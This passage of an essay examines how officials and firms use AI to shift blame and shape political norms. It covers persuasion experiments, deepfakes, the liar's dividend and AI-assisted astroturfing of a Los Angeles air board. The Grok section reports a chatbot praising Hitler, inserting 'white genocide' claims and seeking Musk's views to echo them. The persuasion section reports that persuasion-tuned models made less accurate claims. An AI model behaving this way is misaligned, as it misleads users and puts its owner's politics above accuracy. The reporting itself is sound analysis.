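Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck studied the US Supreme Court's 2015 decision that same-sex couples had a right to marry. Before the decision, they asked more than 1,600 people to read an article about the case, according to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms*. Some versions said the court would probably rule in favour of same-sex marriage, and others said it probably wouldn't. Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms* reports that people who expected a favourable ruling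 were more accepting of same-sex marriage and thought other Americans were too.

The real decision had a narrower effect. In *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, Tankard and Paluck surveyed 1,063 people five times. Immediately after the ruling, participants thought more Americans supported same-sex marriage than they had before, but their own opinions had not reliably changed. Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?* reports that this was true of both liberals and conservatives. The surveys ended four weeks after the decision, too soon to show whether participants' opinions changed later.

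People might have trusted the court to know which way the country was moving, or noticed the celebrations. In May 2022, a leak revealed that the court was about to end the constitutional right to abortion, which helped to separate these explanations. A different panel of 3,000 people again did not change their own opinions, but they now thought that more Americans supported legal abortion than before. This shift was half the size of the one in 2015 and was in the opposite direction to the court's position. Behavioral Scientist suggests that people judge norms mainly by the public reaction to a decision, which in 2022 included prominent protests.

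So an official can't make an act seem normal just by doing it. If the act provokes visible anger, people may become more certain that most of the country rejects it. An AI proxy could weaken that reaction by leaving protesters without a clear target. And when a policy harms people one at a time, as Robodebt did, their neighbours may see no sign that anything is wrong with it.

A court that rules in favour of something has approved it, whereas a parliament that never discusses an official's act may simply be busy. The marriage and abortion research therefore supports the claim that people infer norms from public events, but it doesn't show what they infer when a parliament says nothing.

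Institutions can also provoke a backlash. Some researchers found that attitudes to gay people did not change overall after the 2015 ruling, but that conservatives became less supportive of gay rights and more prejudiced. In states that had never legalised same-sex marriage, anti-gay bias increased after the federal ruling. Eric Hehman, senior author of the state study, told McGill University (2019) that support in those states may not have reached the point where a majority would accept the decision. He also thinks that laws and attitudes may reinforce each other, which makes it hard to tell how much of any change a law has caused.

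The same act can widen the range of policies one group accepts and narrow the range another accepts. Average acceptance across the country could then stay the same while supporters became bolder and opponents more hostile.

### Getting used to decisions by machines

When an AI system carries out a policy, such as cancelling grants because of their subject, the public might come to accept the policy, as it might if people carried it out. It might also come to accept machines making that kind of decision, whatever the policy. A person can accept one without the other, for example by welcoming automated tax audits but opposing the tax, or by supporting strict visa rules but wanting a person to apply them.

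Technology experts often predict that people will accept automated decisions once they get used to them. Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv tested this in a field experiment described in King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026). In February 2023 they surveyed American workers on an online labour platform about using algorithms in public policy, then offered them more work. About three days later, each worker learned whether they had been given a task paying $3 or a duller-sounding one paying $1. Some were told that an algorithm had made the decision, and others that a member of staff had. The assignment was actually random, and everyone did the same job.

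The workers' job was to rate eight comments by experts. One group read comments that were mostly optimistic about AI, another read mostly pessimistic ones, and a third read comments about fashion. Four to seven days later, what looked like a different employer sent them another survey, which 1,502 of them completed. They said whether they would support having an algorithm instead of a human make decisions such as granting parole, allocating food stamps and approving visas.

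Having an algorithm as a boss made no detectable difference to these answers. Even workers the algorithm had denied the better task did not turn against its use in government. Yet almost three quarters of the algorithm group remembered that an algorithm had assigned their task, and people with an algorithmic boss were less satisfied and put in less effort.

Reading comments about the benefits of AI made workers 12 percentage points more likely to support using it to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal construction, compared with reading no comments about AI. Reading about its risks made them 8 points less likely. Initial sceptics also became more favourable after reading the optimistic comments. Views hardly changed on using AI in decisions about punishing individuals, such as parole, which people had opposed most from the start.

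Doing one task for a private employer is very different from living under automated government for years, and long experience might have an effect that a single assignment did not. Only 15 per cent of the workers said they were familiar with ChatGPT. Still, the experiment does not support the idea that contact alone makes people accept automated decisions, and it suggests that what they hear about those decisions matters more.

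Boris Johnson's remark about a "mutant algorithm" gave pupils a reason to distrust algorithms. If people believe an official who blames a machine, the excuse may protect that official now but make the next automated system harder to introduce. The public could become less willing to accept machines even if the policy behind them survived.

Officials may be able to avoid that by keeping a person involved. In research on policing, school admissions and refugee placement, people strongly preferred procedures that combined computers with a lot of human control. But they cared little whether a human did all the work or a computer did most of it. Researchers described the human control to participants, whereas members of the public who see only a signature can't easily tell real control from nominal review.

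### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would be a minister. The state's information technology agency had developed it with Microsoft, and since January it had helped people find documents on the government's online services portal. Rama said that Diella would gradually take over decisions on public contracts and make tenders completely free of corruption. Corruption is a serious problem in Albania and an obstacle to its joining the European Union.

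Diella had much less legal power than its title implied. Albanian ministers have to be adult citizens, and a program cannot be one. The president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the "virtual minister", so he is politically responsible even though a company that loses a contract might blame Diella. The opposition called the appointment unconstitutional, and its members protested that month when the government played a video of Diella addressing parliament.

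When Rama made the announcement, the government did not explain what human oversight there would be. Oversight matters more than whether software can hold office, because people still have to write the criteria for a contract, enter the bids and decide what happens when a bidder objects, and any of them could favour a friend. In December 2025, prosecutors placed the head and deputy head of the agency that had developed Diella under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. The arrests don't establish guilt, but the investigation concerned people, whom prosecutors can question and courts can punish.

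Rama may have had an honest aim, since a program that applied published criteria and kept a full record could make bribery harder. He also took public credit for Diella, so he didn't disown the appointment. The appointment shows that a prime minister thought he could propose a machine as a minister and remain in office, but not that Albanians accept being governed by one. The protests suggest that at least his opponents do not.

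### Persuasion by chatbots

AI could also win support for a policy by arguing for it directly. In May 2025, Francesco Salvi and colleagues reported an experiment in which 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4 online. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it was more persuasive than a human in 64 per cent of the cases where there was a difference. Without that information, it did about as well as a human.

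Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published much larger experiments in *Science* that December. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed a total of 707 political issues with 19 language models. Personalising the arguments helped only a little. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasive effect by up to 51 per cent, and changing its instructions increased it by up to 27 per cent. The models persuaded best when they made many factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. A month after the conversations, between 36 and 42 per cent of the change in opinion remained.

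In December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues reported in *Nature* on chatbot conversations with voters before national elections. In the United States, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. One supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposition voters by around 10 points.

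These are large effects for political persuasion, but researchers paid the participants to have the conversations. A campaign would first have to get people to spend several minutes arguing with its chatbot, and its opponents could use chatbots too.

People's opinions can change separately from what is acceptable to say in public. In the Pittsburgh experiment, public behaviour changed while private behaviour did not. A chatbot could change private opinions without changing public behaviour. Suppose it privately persuades a tenth of a town to support a stigmatised policy. None of them knows about the others, so each may still expect hostility and keep quiet, and a local politician would see no change. Their new opinions would affect the range of acceptable policy only when something made them visible, such as an election, a poll or a few people willing to speak first.

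Private persuasion by a chatbot might also affect public speech by giving users arguments they could later repeat as excuses. The persuasion experiments measured what people thought, but not what they would say under their own name.

### From a disowned act to a new norm

No published study appears to have tested the whole sequence, in which an official carries out a contested act through AI, blames the AI, avoids consequences and thereby makes the act more acceptable to the public. Researchers have tested the steps separately, with different people, acts and countries.

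Even if every link held, the effects might shrink along the way. Suppose that blaming an AI system raises the chance that an act goes unpunished from 50 to 70 per cent, and that an unpunished act leads people to think public support for it is 5 points higher than if someone had been punished. On average, blaming the AI then raises perceived support by 0.2 × 5 = 1 point. If the Pittsburgh estimate applied, public expressions of support would rise by 2.3 points. This isn't a forecast, because the Pittsburgh estimate comes from donations to one organisation and the other inputs are invented. It shows that an excuse can help one official a lot while barely changing public norms, unless many officials use it.

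Blaming a computer error could even make the act less acceptable to the public, because it concedes that the act was wrong. Listeners might conclude that the norm still holds and that the official was afraid to break it openly. If the humanities grants case made such cancellations more acceptable to anyone, the administration's boasting on social media is a more likely cause than the excuse its lawyers made in court.

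An experiment could separate these possibilities. All participants would read about the same act, such as an agency cancelling grants because of their political content. In one group's account, the official would defend the decision. In the second, the official would blame a human subordinate, and in the third, an AI system. Half of each group would also read that a court had punished the official, and the other half that the official had gone unpunished. Participants would then say whom they blamed, what they thought of the act, and how many other people they believed approved of it. They would also decide whether to endorse a similar act publicly, under their own names. Repeating the questions six months later would show whether any change had lasted.

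The most important comparison would be between blaming a subordinate and blaming an AI system. Without it, researchers could mistake the effects of an ordinary excuse for effects specific to AI.

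## Political messages that can be disowned

Politicians already blame subordinates and AI for embarrassing posts and recordings. If people condemn a synthetic video, whoever published it can call it a joke, a staff error or someone else's work. The owner of a chatbot can attribute its political statements to a fault or an unauthorised change. A politician caught on a genuine recording can say AI made it.

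A message can also influence people before anyone has to answer for it, because many people may have seen a video by the time its publisher deletes it.

### A joke, then a staff error

Late on February 5, 2026, someone posted a video on Donald Trump's Truth Social account that showed the faces of Barack and Michelle Obama on the bodies of apes. Most of its 62 seconds alleged tampering with voting machines in the 2020 election. *Trump's racist post about Obamas is deleted after bipartisan backlash* (Barrow and Boak, 2026) traces the Obama frames to an earlier video by a conservative meme maker, which depicted Trump as "King of the Jungle" and leading Democrats as animals. It is unclear whether the meme maker used AI, but any excuse for posting the video could also be used for a synthetic clip.

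White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt initially defended the post, saying that the scene came from "an internet meme video" and telling reporters to stop the "fake outrage". Both Republicans and Democrats condemned it. By about noon the next day, some 12 hours after the video went up, the White House had deleted it and said that a staffer had posted it by mistake. That evening Trump refused to apologise and told reporters, "I didn't make a mistake," according to WYSU's *Trump refuses to apologize after posting racist meme of the Obamas* (2026). He also said he "didn't see the whole video", according to DW's *White House removes racist video of Obamas* (2026).

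The two White House explanations are hard to combine. Calling the video a joke accepts having published it and disputes only what it meant, but blaming a staffer disputes who published it. Blaming a staffer also concedes that the video was unacceptable, since posting a harmless joke would not have been an error.

Barrow and Boak report that the White House did not immediately say how it checks posts, or how the public can tell when Trump himself is posting. Trump uses the account to announce import taxes and threaten military action as well as to share memes. If staff can post there without his approval, he could later disown any of those announcements. Mark Burns, a pastor who supports Trump, advised him to fire the staffer, which would have punished someone without settling who controls the account.

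Politicians can also hide their part in a message from the start. In October 2025, shortly before a Dutch general election, the newspaper de Volkskrant revealed that Maikel Boon and Patrick Crijns, two members of parliament from Geert Wilders's far-right PVV, had secretly run a Facebook page full of AI-generated images. The page was called "We're not filing charges against Geert Wilders", according to DutchReview's *Two right-wing PVV MPs caught creating fake AI images of opposition leader*. Its images often attacked Frans Timmermans, who led the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA. Universiteit Leiden's *Spreading fake AI-generated images of Frans Timmermans is slander* (2025) describes one in which he steals money from white people's bags to give to refugees. Another showed police leading him away in handcuffs, and the replies included at least ten death threats.

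Boon and Crijns did not answer the newspaper's questions, and the page disappeared soon after reporters contacted them. Wilders had shared material from the page on his own X account. He apologised to Timmermans and called the two men's actions "inappropriate and scandalous", but DutchNews' *GroenLinks-PvdA reports PVV MPs over Timmermans AI threats* (2025) says he did not announce any measures against them. Timmermans's party reported them to the police. While the page was anonymous, its managers had not needed an excuse because nobody knew who they were.

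In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received phone calls in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice told Democrats to skip the state's primary. Liberty Nation reports that Steve Kramer, an American political consultant, later acknowledged commissioning the calls and said he meant them as a "wake-up call" about the risks of AI. Such a warning works only if somebody reveals the trick, so a written plan to reveal it, made before the calls went out, would support his account.

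A synthetic recording made as a joke or warning can be honest, but it can lose that context as people pass it on. Cartoonists also put politicians in scenes that never happened, but they usually sign their work, and readers know what a cartoon is. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) describes fakes that members of the Sudanese public made to mock politicians or raise awareness. One, from March 2024, appeared to capture the leader of the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces conspiring with civilian politicians. Other people shared it as authentic even after it had been exposed as AI-generated, and national television helped spread it.

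### "An unauthorized modification"

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to users on X, the social network Musk also owns. On May 14, 2025, it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions, such as how many times HBO had changed its name. SpaceDaily reported that when a user asked why, Grok answered that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the subject.

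Someone soon deleted many of the replies. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, then announced that "an unauthorized modification was made" to Grok's prompt, the standing instructions that shape its answers. The change directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI said whoever made the change had bypassed its code review, and that the company promised extra checks. xAI also published Grok's prompts.

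With this explanation, xAI admitted that a person had given Grok the instruction, which it would not have done by saying "the AI malfunctioned". But it did not identify that person, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI didn't say what had happened to the staff involved. Musk had previously accused South Africa's leaders of "openly pushing for genocide of white people". That made people suspect him, but it is not evidence that he ordered the change. An employee could have made it to please him or to embarrass him.

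The Decoder (2025) points out that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February. Even if both explanations were true, the company was at least careless, because it had failed twice in three months to control who could rewrite the instructions of a chatbot with a large political audience.

In July, xAI blamed code for Grok's offensive posts. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had updated its published instructions over the Independence Day weekend to tell Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On July 8, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". It also insulted Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. According to eWeek, Turkish authorities opened a criminal investigation and a court restricted access to Grok's content.

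xAI apologised for Grok's "horrific behavior". Its statement, quoted by The Post Millennial, said that an update on the night of July 7 had unexpectedly brought in "a set of deprecated instructions", meaning instructions the company no longer intended to use. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* adds that, according to xAI, the update had made Grok susceptible to extremist posts by X users.

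The old instructions and the new one about political incorrectness may both have contributed. xAI said it had restored the old ones by accident, but it had chosen to add the new one. Outsiders could not tell how much each mattered. xAI could have found out by asking Grok the same questions with and without each instruction, and published the results.

xAI disclosed another problem that month, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). When people asked the latest version, Grok 4, what it thought about something, its reasoning was that as an AI it had no opinion, and it searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to match the company's views. xAI changed the prompt to stop this. A chatbot can therefore repeat its owner's politics without anyone ordering it to, much as nobody at Fox News seems to have decided to lie about Dominion. The company could truthfully say that nobody told the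 chatbot to do this, but it would still be the only one able to change it.

In November 2026, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued X and SpaceX, which is now Grok's parent company, over sexualised images that Grok had made of people without their consent. Barmann (2026) says in *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* that some of the people shown were teenagers. The images were not political messages, but the attorneys general reject the idea that they resulted from a malfunction. They allege that Grok had a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity (Scripps News, *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*, 2026) and that weak safeguards "were a feature" (Outlook India, *'Weak Safeguards Were A Feature'*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on these claims, and internal messages about the safeguards would be much better evidence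 for them than the images themselves.

People often blame the chatbot in such cases, and Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, argue that this reaction can be useful. They accept that blaming AI can shield the people behind it, but think the kind of blame can show investigators where to look. If people say they don't understand what a system did, its makers have probably explained too little. If people say it overruled them, someone has given it too much authority. If people are angry that it crossed a moral line, as when Grok praised Hitler, investigators should look at who decided how it was designed and what it was allowed to say.

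### Calling real footage fake

The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron described a different danger in 2019. As the public learns that convincing fakes exist, a guilty person can more plausibly claim that genuine evidence is fake. They called this benefit the *liar's dividend*.

In September 2025, reporters asked Trump about a video of someone throwing something out of an upper window of the White House. His press team had already indicated that it was real. Trump replied, "No, that's probably AI," and added that if something "really bad" happened, "maybe I'll have to just blame AI." An Associated Press report in Sentinel Colorado contrasts this with 2016, when he gave a qualified apology for his recorded remarks about touching women without their consent. He had little to gain from dismissing the window video, and he may have been joking about the rest. But a politician who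 says he might falsely blame AI gives people a reason to doubt him if he later claims that something is AI.

On the same day, Venezuela's communications minister, Freddy Ñáñez, said that a video the Trump administration had published of a US strike on a boat in the Caribbean was "very likely" made with AI, and described an "almost cartoonish animation". The administration said that the strike had killed 11 people. Ñáñez's claim differed from the usual liar's dividend because he was disputing another government's account of an act for which it had claimed responsibility. If people had believed him, they would have had less reason to ask Washington to justify the deaths.

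Such claims can also be partly right. After riots in France in October 2026, President Emmanuel Macron accused foreign leaders of amplifying AI-generated images. *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that both real and fabricated images were circulating, but Macron did not specify which ones he meant. Nobody can check a claim that doesn't identify the images, and it may lead people to doubt the genuine recordings too.

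A politician's opponents can exploit the same doubt. In Gabon, an allegation that a video showing the president in good health was a deepfake (a convincing fake made with AI) helped set off a failed military coup. In March 2026, during the war in Iran, Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu posted a "proof of life" video, according to a New York Times report cited in the encyclopedia article *Liar's dividend*.

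### Whether the lie pays

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five online survey experiments that tested the idea with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants learned about real incidents in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Some saw no response from the politician, while others read an invented statement in which the politician falsely called the story fake. One version of the statement stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another accused political opponents of a smear. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

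When participants had read about the scandal, false denials raised support for the politician. Denials that stressed uncertainty raised it by an average of 0.17 standard deviations, and those that accused opponents raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, 44 per cent of those who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who read a false denial. Even people from the opposing party became more favourable towards the politician.

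The lie mostly failed when participants had watched the scandal on video. Two experiments tested this, each with both versions of the statement, and only one of the four comparisons showed a gain. In November 2022, just after the midterm elections, accusing opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. Schiff and colleagues suggest that partisan feeling was stronger then, or that more people had heard of deepfakes. The share who had not heard of them was 22 per cent in the first experiment and 8 per cent in the November 2022 one. The medium may not explain the whole difference between the video and text results, because the statements also differed slightly. Politicians called the videos deepfakes, whereas they denied that the written stories were true and called them misinformation.

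In another experiment, with 2,996 people and written scandals only, Schiff and colleagues compared the claim of misinformation with an apology and with a plain denial. The claim of misinformation earned 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology. The plain denial did not earn significantly more support than the apology or significantly less than the claim of misinformation. It therefore remains unclear from the experiments whether a liar gains more support by claiming misinformation than by simply denying the story.

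It is also unclear how the lie works. In the last experiment, 44 per cent of those who saw no response believed the politician had made the remark, compared with about 36 per cent of those who read a false denial. Earlier experiments used a vaguer question and found no reliable change in belief. Calling the story fake did not reduce trust in the media compared with staying silent, though trust was already low. In a separate experiment, Schiff and colleagues found that fact-checking can eliminate the politician's gain.

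Video may no longer protect the public so well against politicians who disown what they said or did. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) reports an experiment run in Germany in early 2024 with a final sample of 182 people, most of them students. Participants watched genuine footage of an American state politician slurring a speech and read that the politician was allegedly drunk. They then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the Republican in one video averaged 4.39 after the false claim and 2.97 after the apology. The Democrat in the other video averaged 4.07 after the false claim and 3.01 after the apology.

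This large difference does not directly contradict the American results. Schiff and colleagues compared false claims about video with silence, whereas Grohmann and colleagues compared them with an apology, which confirms that the politician was drunk. The false claim did make participants more likely to think that someone had manipulated the video, but that belief accounted for only about a sixth of the difference in ratings (0.20 of 1.22 points). Much of the rest may be because confessing lowered the politician's ratings. The participants also had no stake in either politician and knew little or nothing about them.

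Outside experiments, a false claim that AI made a recording can fail to persuade people. In July 2023, the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol said that AI had produced a leaked recording of him and two other men, but the recording was authentic. Mohamed examined 105 of the most-liked replies to his statement on X and found that 91.4 per cent expressed distrust of it and 1.9 per cent expressed trust. Popular replies don't represent the Sudanese public, and some people already distrusted Ardol. Many people who replied argued that AI couldn't imitate several people talking over each other and sharing local jokes. That argument was reasonable in 2023 but gets weaker as the technology improves, so more people might believe the same lie now.

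Even a true claim that a video is fake may not protect a politician. Muharrem İnce, a candidate in Turkey's 2023 presidential election, said that an explicit video of him was a deepfake, but he still left the race.

### Are these messages trial balloons?

A trial balloon is an idea that a politician makes public, often through someone else, to see how people react before committing to it. A synthetic video seems well suited to this, because its publisher can claim it if people like it and disown it if they don't.

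The excuse alone doesn't prove that anyone had such a plan. Evidence from before publication would be stronger, such as a message proposing to watch the reaction, an excuse drafted in advance, or a poll commissioned to measure the effect. The publisher's later actions could also be evidence, for example if a party adopted a policy soon after its synthetic video about that policy proved popular.

On this test, the Obama video was probably not a trial balloon. *Anger in White House over now-deleted Obamas post* (Talcott, 2026) cites a person with direct knowledge who said that Trump had not seen the video before it was posted and that aides were angry with whoever was responsible. An unnamed source close to the White House has an obvious reason to say so. But the video did not propose anything the White House could later adopt, and it was one of dozens of posts Trump's account shared that night,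 so haste is a believable explanation.

The Dutch page is a better candidate for a testing ground. Boon and Crijns could see which images drew the most likes, and Wilders reused some of the page's material under his own name. But no one has established that he knew who ran the page or that he chose images by how well they had done there.

People can also learn what the public tolerates without planning to. Barrow and Boak note that Trump's and the White House's accounts frequently share memes and AI-generated videos, and that his allies usually call them humour. If staff post large numbers of these and delete only the few that cause an uproar, they learn from the rest what they can get away with. Disowning the failures keeps the political risk low.

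These episodes don't show that the public's views move. Researchers don't appear to have measured opinion before and after any of them in a way that would isolate the effect. The visible reaction to the Obama video went against its publisher. Republicans who had stayed silent during earlier controversies, including several who faced difficult elections that year, criticised the post. Tim Scott, the Senate's only Black Republican, called it "the most racist thing I've seen out of this White House". People judge norms partly by such reactions, so the episode may have strengthened the norm that the video violated.

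Experiments suggest that synthetic messages can affect people even when they know or suspect that AI was involved. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which deepfakes reduced support for the politicians they targeted, even among viewers who suspected a fake. Fact-checks did not fully repair the damage. These findings concern opinions of politicians and may not apply to whether people accept a policy.

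*Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which messages about public policies shifted participants' views by almost 10 points. It made no difference whether a label named AI or a human expert as the author, though most participants believed the labels. So if a minister's office publishes a persuasive case for a harsh policy and later says that a chatbot wrote it, readers may stay persuaded. However, the participants saw the label with the message, and nobody later withdrew the argument or apologised for it.

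## Simulated public support

Political actors can avoid responsibility for a message by making it seem to come from someone else. A company that opposes a regulation can pay for thousands of emails to the regulator, each signed with a local resident's name, so that officials see public anger and not the company behind it. A paid campaign made to look like spontaneous public support is usually called *astroturfing*, after a brand of artificial grass. The practice is older than AI, but AI can write a different email for each name at little expense, so that the emails no longer look like copies.

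### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. It spent nearly two years on two rules meant to steer buyers from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric heat pumps. The rules set rising sales targets for heat pumps and charged manufacturers $50 to $500 for each gas appliance sold. They did not ban gas heaters, as Takemura explains in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* The agency estimated that the cleaner air would save about 2,500 lives.

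The rules attracted more than 20,000 emails in opposition, whereas most items on the board's agenda attract fewer than ten public comments. In June 2025 the board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5 and sent them back to a committee.

In February 2026 the Los Angeles Times used public records to trace the emails to CiviClick, a Washington company that calls itself "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". The investigation, which GovTech republished as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, reports that Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, used CiviClick to run the campaign.

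Klink and CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, had already publicly described their success in *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*, a sponsored interview in Campaigns and Elections. Klink said he had needed "real emails from real voters" quickly, and that CiviClick had told him, "these are the results that we guarantee". Clevinger said the firm had contacted more than half a million people from its database, which works out at about one email for every 25 people. When the agency amended the rules halfway through, they ran the campaign again and produced three times as many emails. A firm with a long enough list can guarantee how many strangers will share an opinion because it can keep contacting people until it reaches the number.

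The agency's staff had doubts about the emails. One email thanked the agency's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule the agency had written. Staff asked 172 people whose names were on comments whether they had sent them. Of the five who replied, two said they had and three said they knew nothing about the emails.

Klink defended the campaign in a statement to the Los Angeles Times. He said the agency had done a poor job of telling people what the rules would cost, so he had used "a trusted partner" to inform them and make it easy for them to write to the board. He added that almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups had also opposed the rules. Those opponents were real, although Takemura reports that Southern California Gas and its allies had spread misleading information about the rules and encouraged mayors to speak against them.

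### From the client to the vote

Klink did not tell the newspaper who paid for the campaign or how much it cost. He is a partner at the lobbying firm California Strategies, whose clients include Sempra, the parent company of Southern California Gas. This connection is a good reason to ask whether Sempra paid for the campaign, but it doesn't show that it did.

An unnamed client paid a consultant, who hired a platform that sent emails under residents' names. The agency's staff counted the emails, and the board then voted. Each email showed a resident's name and no sign of the client. The board had no obvious person to hold accountable, because the emails seemed to come from thousands of private citizens, who are not expected to justify their opinions to a regulator.

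Intermediaries can also describe their role in different ways. In the sponsored interview, Clevinger said that "we generated more than 20,000 constituent messages" and credited his firm's "superior data, technology, and execution". About a month later, a reporter asked him about a different campaign, in North Carolina, where residents had denied sending emails. *How mass emails eroded support for a North Carolina pipeline* (Soraghan, 2025) reports that he replied that CiviClick "does not run campaigns for anyone" and was only "a conduit". CiviClick may well have done less in North Carolina, but his general denial is hard to reconcile with the interview. His change of account resembles Montgomery's, with one version for potential clients and another for critics.

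In the California case, the emails distance the client from the message because residents seem to have written them. They would do this equally well if low-paid clerks had typed every one. Nobody in the case has blamed an AI system.

### What the evidence shows

The investigation says it is not clear how the campaign used AI, despite the headline GovTech gave it. Clevinger has since denied that the campaign used AI at all, though he told Takemura that CiviClick offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. Futurism found that the company advertises an "AI powered automatic message generator" with "auto-randomizing" messages, which shows only what clients could buy. Varied wording in the letters would not prove that AI wrote them, because simple software can also vary letters by shuffling prewritten sentences. CiviClick's records could show whether the campaign used AI.

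The evidence on consent is stronger but still limited. Three people denied sending the emails that carried their names, which is enough to justify an investigation but provides almost no evidence about the other 20,000. Of the 172 people contacted, 167 never answered. The share of false emails among the 172 could be anywhere from about 2 per cent (3 emails), if all 167 had sent theirs, to about 99 per cent (170 emails), if none had. The agency therefore said that it could not draw a conclusion about the whole batch.

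Staff also found that several emails in different people's names came from the same CiviClick address. The shared address looks suspicious, but a platform that sends messages with people's consent might also use one.

Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote, and Klink said in a sponsored article that CiviClick's work "made the ultimate difference". Klink and CiviClick had a commercial reason to say so, and supporters of the rules have a reason to agree, because it makes the defeat look illegitimate. The board was under other pressure too. About 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about costs, and the region's federal prosecutor had threatened to sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances. But one member changing sides would have produced a tie, so even a small influence could have mattered. Records showing whether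 any of the seven opponents changed position after the emails arrived would be much better evidence than anyone's opinion of the campaign.

Environmental groups asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate. Twenty-two state and local elected officials later made a similar request, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign*. Neither office had opened a formal investigation by mid-March 2026, and neither appears to have publicly announced one by early December. So no authority has established who paid, how many residents agreed to the emails, or whether anyone broke the law.

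### Two similar campaigns

An industry group called the Common Sense Coalition used a platform named Speak4 to email members of the San Francisco Bay Area's regional air board. Sierra Club's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents' Identities* reports that a watchdog group obtained 85 of these emails, and that the San Francisco Chronicle found at least 10 whose supposed senders had not consented. The Sierra Club is campaigning for the rules, but the finding about consent is the newspaper's. It is better evidence than the Los Angeles sample because it means that roughly 12 per cent or more of the known emails were unauthorised. Speak4 advertises AI features, but it is again unclear whether AI wrote the emails.

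The North Carolina campaign supported an expansion of the Transco gas pipeline by the energy company Williams. Each of Forsyth County's seven commissioners received 1,000 to 1,500 nearly identical emails, by one commissioner's count. When two commissioners replied, constituents said they had not sent the emails. The board's Republican chairman told a Williams employee that these people "didn't know who Transco was".

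Atchie apologised and said the company had asked outside groups to contact the commissioners. He said the senders had opted in. When a commissioner asked whether they had agreed to this particular message, he answered that they did so "on a holistic basis of energy infrastructure". A Williams spokesperson said that residents had completed each step and sent the emails themselves, and that some might have forgotten.

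Consent can therefore mean writing a letter, approving one that somebody else drafted, or having once ticked a box in favour of affordable energy. Campaign groups of all kinds rely on form letters, and a form letter does express a person's view if that person has read and approved it. A box ticked long ago gives a commissioner very little evidence of what the resident thinks about 24 miles of new pipe.

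The commissioners, four Republicans and three Democrats, then voted unanimously for a resolution raising safety and environmental concerns about the pipeline. One of them, Dan Besse, said the sloppy emails had not caused the result but had not helped Williams either. Simulated support can backfire when officials check it, which was easy here because seven commissioners in a single county could reply to a few constituents.

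### What false comments do to a count

Suppose a board receives 200 real comments on a proposed rule, and 120 of them, or 60 per cent, support it. Someone then sends 1,000 fake comments against it. Apparent support falls to 120 of 1,200 comments, or 10 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind.

A campaign could reverse the apparent majority with far fewer false comments. Adding 41 brings the total to 241 and lowers support to 49.8 per cent. A flood of 1,000 makes staff suspicious, as it did in Los Angeles, but 41 extra emails with varied wording probably would not.

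Even the original 60 per cent describes only the people who chose to comment, who may differ from other residents. Officials have still treated comments as a rough sign of how strongly people feel, because commenting takes some effort. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator, worries that AI can remove that effort. In Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, he asks how a mayor or senator can then know "what really matters to the public". This problem arises even when every sender is real. The magazine mentions a British service that lets a person object to housing developments and automatically sends the objection to every project under review.

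### Personas that adapt

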